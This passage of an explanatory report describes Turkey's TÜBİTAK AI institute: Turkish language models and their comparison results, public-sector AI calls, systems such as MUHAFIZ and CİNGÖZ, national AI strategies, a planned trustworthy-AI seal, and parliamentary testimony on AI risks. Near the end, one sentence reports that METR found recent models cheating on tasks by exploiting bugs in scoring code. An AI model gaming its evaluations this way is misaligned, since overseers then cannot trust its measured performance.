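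VNGRS followed later in 2025 with Kumru, which it also trained from scratch on Turkish text and shared publicly. BİLGE will therefore arrive more than a year after a private Turkish company's model of the same kind.

Yıldız Technical University used a cheaper method. Its Turkish Gemma 9B is derived from Google's Gemma 2 9B, according to *Sungur-9B Overview*, which describes a later model built on Turkish Gemma 9B. The university's researchers asked people to choose the better of two models' answers to the same question. The model card, ytu-ce-cosmos' *Turkish Gemma 9b v0.1*, gives the share of comparisons each model won.

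| Model | Developer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 57.9% |
| Turkish Gemma 9B | Yıldız | 57.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 54.1% |
| Turkish Llama 8B | Yıldız | 36.9% |

The extra training in Turkish seems to have helped. Turkish Gemma beat the model it was based on by three percentage points and nearly matched a Google model three times its size. But Gemma 3 12B, a newer and only slightly larger model, did better without special adaptation to Turkish. Newer models could also outperform BİLGE, because foreign developers have released several generations of them since BİLGEM began its work.

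## What does it do for ministries and for AI policy?

The institute also helps public bodies work out what they need from AI and contributes to national AI policy. However, other parts of BİLGEM built several of the best-known systems that ministries use, and many of the policy tasks belong to TÜBİTAK as a whole.

### The public-sector call

Public bodies can get help with AI through TÜBİTAK's public-sector call (1007). Unlike a company in the ecosystem call, a public body only has to bring a problem, and outside teams then compete to solve it.

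KAMAG, TÜBİTAK's support group for public research, opened the latest round on 2 March 2026. According to TÜBİTAK's *Public Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem–2026 Call is Open for Applications* (2026), it has three stages:

1. Public bodies apply with their needs.
2. A commission made up of the Cybersecurity Directorate, KAMAG and the institute ranks the needs. The ten at the top each get a technical requirements document.
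3. Organisations that want to carry out the projects submit proposals.

The requirements document is important because a public body often knows what is going wrong but not what to ask a supplier for. A pensions agency that wants a system to find false claims, for example, has to specify which records the system may read, how many false claims it must catch and how many honest people it may wrongly flag. Without those figures, the agency can't compare proposals properly or reject a system that works badly.

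The institute therefore helps decide which needs go forward. It has more influence here than in the ecosystem call, where TEYDEB runs the scoring.

TÜBİTAK's president, Aydın, described the call to the parliamentary commission in February 2025 and compared the competition to a public tender. According to the minutes published by Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi, he said TÜBİTAK had worked with the patent office, the Court of Accounts, the Social Security Institution and the Turkish Statistical Institute. He did not say what the teams had built for them or whether anyone was using it. He added that TÜBİTAK also opens such calls for needs other than AI, so his list is evidence of demand but not of working AI systems.

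At the time, the Presidency's Digital Transformation Office coordinated this work. The office is not on the 2026 commission, so the Cybersecurity Directorate has probably taken over its role in the call.

### Systems from other parts of BİLGEM

Haklıdır also told the commission about several systems that public bodies were already using. He presented them as the work of BİLGEM's Information Technologies Institute, not his own institute.

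MUHAFIZ helps the Ministry of Trade's customs officers. It takes in 85 terabytes of data a week and runs ten AI applications. An officer needs about 20 minutes to check a customs declaration, and Haklıdır said MUHAFIZ does it in milliseconds. It once picked out a shipment that contained only right shoes. The importer could pay less tax by bringing in the left ones separately.

He said the system was 99% accurate and caught 99% of false declarations. Even at those rates, it could raise many false alarms. If one declaration in a thousand were false and the system classified 99% of both honest and false declarations correctly, it would flag about ten honest declarations for every false one.

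Another system, DERİNGÖRÜ, recognises faces. After the earthquakes of February 2023, BİLGEM gave the family ministry access to it overnight. The ministry compared photographs of children in hospitals with those in missing-child notices, and Haklıdır said this helped return 456 children to their families.

Parliament is also a customer and has used BİLGEM's speech recognition since October 2024 to draft its minutes, which stenographers then correct. Haklıdır put the accuracy at 98% to 99%. The minutes of his talk contain several mishearings, but it is unclear whether the software or a person made them.

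### AI tools for teachers

TÜBİTAK and the Ministry of National Education were developing AI tools for teachers. Teachers would use a Turkish generative model to write lesson plans, timetables and class material for grades 1 to 12. Haklıdır wanted the results to fit the Turkish curriculum, so that teachers would not have to rely on a foreign product. Image and audio tools were to follow.

He said "we" when he described the project, but explained that he meant TÜBİTAK and the organisations around it. The institute was probably involved, since he said elsewhere that it works with the ministry on education. The ministry also supplied training data for BİLGEM's language model. BİLGEM was turning the lessons on ÖBA, an online platform for teachers, into text.

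Haklıdır gave no release date and no results from classrooms. A trial should measure whether teachers save time after checking the material for mistakes, since a lesson plan that needs a lot of correction may save none.

### CİNGÖZ and the detection of deepfakes

CİNGÖZ is a BİLGEM project to detect deepfakes, which are fake images and videos made with AI. SSB, the defence industry agency, supports it. The Information Technologies Institute most likely runs the project, since Haklıdır referred back to it when presenting that institute's computer vision group.

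The project is a competition between 12 start-ups, with rewards for those that do well in each phase. The start-ups make deepfakes as well as detect them, since Haklıdır argued that nobody can detect fakes without being able to produce them. Together they were working on about 40 algorithms. One kind looks for signs of blood flow in a face, because skin changes colour very slightly with every heartbeat and a fake face may not show this convincingly.

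Deepfake makers can learn to imitate the signal that any such method relies on. Using many different methods helps, because a fake that passes one test may fail another. But the number of algorithms is a poor guide to how well they work together on new fakes.

In February 2025 Haklıdır said that the project had 22 months left, so it was due to end in early December 2026. He expected Turkey to have 40 state-of-the-art algorithms by then. Cahit Özkan, a deputy from Denizli, asked him to explain this unusually precise promise. Aydın passed on this question and another about Turkish-made graphics processors, and Haklıdır answered only the second.

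### The National AI Strategy

Haklıdır said that the state set up the institute so that the National AI Strategy could be carried out properly. The Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Industry and Technology wrote the strategy, which has 6 priorities, 24 objectives and 119 measures. CBDDO's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), published by the office, lists these targets for 2025:

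- AI contributes 5% of GDP.
- 50,000 people work in AI, and central and local government employ 1,000 people in the field.
- 10,000 people have a graduate degree in AI.
- Turkey is among the top 20 countries in international AI rankings.

The institute's main task under the strategy was to host "Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories", where organisations could define problems, share data and test AI systems together. The industry ministry was to coordinate the laboratories, and the Digital Transformation Office was to run a separate programme for public bodies. The institute now helps with both kinds of work through the ecosystem call and the public-sector call.

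A steering committee led by the vice-president met every three months to review progress, according to Haklıdır. But when the İzmir deputy Mehmet Ali Çelebi asked in the strategy's final year how close Turkey was to its two employment targets, Aydın talked about scholarships, contests and new degree programmes and gave no figure.

Haklıdır mentioned that one index placed Turkey seventh. He was discussing the country's legal and cybersecurity environment, so the rank may apply only to that part of the index.

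### The 2024–25 action plan

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more than a year after the strategy. The government responded with an additional action plan for 2024–25, which puts more weight on generative AI. Haklıdır's personal page lists him as a co-author of the plan, part of which his own institute has to carry out.

He grouped TÜBİTAK's tasks under three headings:

| Area | TÜBİTAK's tasks |
|---|---|
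| Rules and governance | Standards for generative AI, an audit guide for algorithms, the trustworthy-AI seal, a community around the Turkish language model |
| Funding and skills | Research grants, scholarships, Turkish generative AI applications, measuring the social and economic effects of AI |
| Data and infrastructure | A central data space for public bodies, a common technical design, tools for voluntary audits, a national AI portal, a study of computing needs |

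The institute is responsible for only some of these. It works on the seal, while TÜSSİDE, TÜBİTAK's management institute, is measuring the effects of AI. ULAKBİM, which runs TÜBİTAK's academic network and computing centre, has a leading role in the data space.

TÜBİTAK is not always in charge of the actions it takes part in. *Ulusal Yapay Zeka Stratejisi 2024 2025*, a table of the plan's actions, lists the body responsible for each action and the others that take part. For state scholarships abroad, for example, the education ministry is responsible and TÜBİTAK is one of four other participants.

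### The plan for 2026–2030

President Erdoğan presented a new AI action plan on 13 June 2026, at the summit where the government also unveiled BİLGE. The plan has four parts, "Recognise", "Benefit", "Produce" and "Govern", with four actions in each, according to TRT Haber's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan, Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı'nı paylaştı*. BTA's *Turkiye Launches USD 10 Billion AI Action Plan Through 2030* reports that the plan came into force by presidential decree.

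Much of the plan is about investment. The government wants to attract at least $10 billion, mainly from private companies, for data centres, cloud computing and other AI infrastructure. It also wants at least 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, according to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Türkiye's new AI action plan*. Bıyıklı (2026) reported in *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan* that there will be a national AI literacy programme for the general public.

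None of these headline goals is specific to the institute. The government has also created two new offices, which may matter more to it. TURKSAM's *Türkiye Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* identifies them as a Directorate General of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence at the industry ministry and a Directorate General of Public Artificial Intelligence under the Presidency.

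They could give the institute clearer partners, but they could also take over some of its policy work. The public AI directorate has an interest in the same government projects as the commission for the public-sector call.

### The trustworthy-AI seal

In 2021 the government planned to test a seal for trustworthy AI. By February 2025 the institute was developing the seal with the Turkish Standards Institution (TSE) and the Digital Transformation Office. An AI system would have to pass an audit to receive it.

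Haklıdır described trustworthy AI using the principles in the national strategy, which include fairness, transparency, security and accountability. Accountability means that somebody can explain what a system does and answer for it. The audit guide for algorithms is meant to let auditors check for this.

He wanted the audit to go beyond a questionnaire. One planned tool is a program that communicates directly with the AI system under review. It could, for example, send a bank's credit system two applications that are identical except that one is from a man and the other from a woman, and compare the decisions. This would be harder to cheat than a form, on which a company can describe its system as fair without having tested it.

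The seal differs from certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that TSE has adopted. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for risks. A well-run company can still produce a biased system, which is a good reason to test the system itself as well. As of February 2025, TSE had trained auditors for the standard and was about to start certification.

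The seal was less advanced. Haklıdır still spoke of it in the future tense, which suggests nobody had received one, and he did not say which of the three partners would issue it. TSE would be the natural choice, because the institute helps companies develop AI and, if it issued the seal, would sometimes have to judge systems it had worked on. The Digital Transformation Office's share may have passed to the Cybersecurity Directorate, as it seems to have done in the public-sector call.

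Haklıdır called the seal the first of its kind in the world but did not compare it with any foreign scheme. The seal's value will depend more on how strict the audit is and whether public bodies require the seal when they buy AI.

### TÜBİTAK's policy for its own use of AI

In March 2026 TÜBİTAK adopted an internal AI policy, separate from national policy. *Yapay Zekâ Politikası* (2026) covers TÜBİTAK's headquarters and all its centres and institutes, so it applies to the AI institute.

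Under the policy, a person must supervise AI-assisted decisions and give the final approval. TÜBİTAK also has to follow data protection law and use ISO/IEC 42001 as a reference. All staff should learn the basics of AI, and researchers should have access to advanced training.

Under its AI policy, TÜBİTAK wants to develop Turkish technology in critical areas, such as national security and Turkish language models. For routine work such as managing documents, it may use any proven product, Turkish or foreign. This is sensible because building everything at home would be slow and expensive. But the policy doesn't explain how to classify cases in between, such as an ordinary document system that may contain confidential grant applications.

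A new AI Coordination Group, which includes representatives from TÜBİTAK's units, is responsible for implementing the policy. The AI institute has no special role in it. The policy contains no deadlines or numerical targets, so it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is working.

### Seats in international bodies

Haklıdır represents Turkey in the OECD's network of AI experts and belongs to its working group on trustworthy AI. The group mostly writes frameworks, and he tries to get them used in Turkey.

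He has also worked in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France founded and which was merging with the OECD in early 2025. His group there, which included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published advice on detecting AI-generated content. He sits on a NATO review board for data and AI, and has said he tries to align the alliance's needs with those of Turkish defence. His personal page also lists work on AI ethics at UNESCO.

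These seats let the institute learn about new rules early and comment on drafts. They don't give it much power, because the OECD's frameworks and UNESCO's recommendation leave it to each country to act.

### What the institute told parliament about the risks

In February 2025 Haklıdır largely followed the international AI safety report that Bengio had led, with contributions from 30 countries, including Turkey. He discussed four main risks:

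- **Disinformation.** Criminals were already using fake voices and videos of celebrities on social media. He said that fraud was where AI had its greatest economic potential.
- **Bias.** He and his colleagues had examined 200 algorithms for detecting Covid-19 in medical images. They found that 88% put women at a disadvantage, because the training data contained more men.
- **Invented answers.** A language model may make something up when it has too little information.
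- **Concentration of power.** An employee of a global company had told him that nobody could match its stock of AI chips, even by buying every chip made over the next ten years. The employee had just praised AI for making the world more democratic. Haklıdır replied that this was closer to dictatorship.

As an example of invented answers, he said that two American lawyers were disbarred for citing cases that did not exist. He probably meant a 2023 New York case in which the judge fined two lawyers $5,000 but did not disbar them.

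He was much less worried about general AI, which could match people at everything. He expected it around 2040 and thought company leaders who predicted it sooner were trying to keep investors interested. In his view, AI could reason only at a basic level and still needed human programmers.

His view of AI's reasoning soon looked mistaken. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. His date of 2040 could still be right, but the company leaders' shorter forecasts now look much more reasonable than he suggested.

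### The deputies' questions

Sema Silkin Ün, a deputy from Denizli, asked whether the speakers were too relaxed. She said they had talked about AI as a tool they fully controlled, and she found that hard to believe. Haklıdır answered that Turkey had a long-standing policy and was developing the technology as well as following it. Aydın said that people set AI's limits, but neither speaker explained what would happen if a system exceeded them.

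In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that recent models had cheated on some of its tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring code.

Zülküf Uçar, a deputy from Van, asked twice whether Turkey needed a law like the European Union's AI Act. Aydın compared AI with medicines, which have to go through trials before sale, but did not answer yes or no. He described TÜBİTAK's job as providing infrastructure, technology and trained people. Haklıdır later said that the industry ministry and a group of lawyers were preparing to comply with the EU's rules.

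Two deputies raised reports that personal data had leaked from government systems. Ün asked whether all ministries coordinated their data security with TÜBİTAK, and got no direct answer.

The sharpest exchange was about planned American limits on AI chip exports. Fatih Sinan Esen, a TÜBİTAK expert, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built good models with limited hardware. Utku Çakırözer, a deputy from Eskişehir, called this a defensive reflex and asked for help solving the problem instead.

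Haklıdır said Turkey would still be able to buy 50,000 chips a year, which he considered plenty. ULAKBİM's director, Mehmet Mirat Satoğlu, said 50,000 chips would cost about $2.5 billion and that Turkey was some way from investing that much. Money was therefore a tighter limit than the American rule, which the US government withdrew in May 2025.
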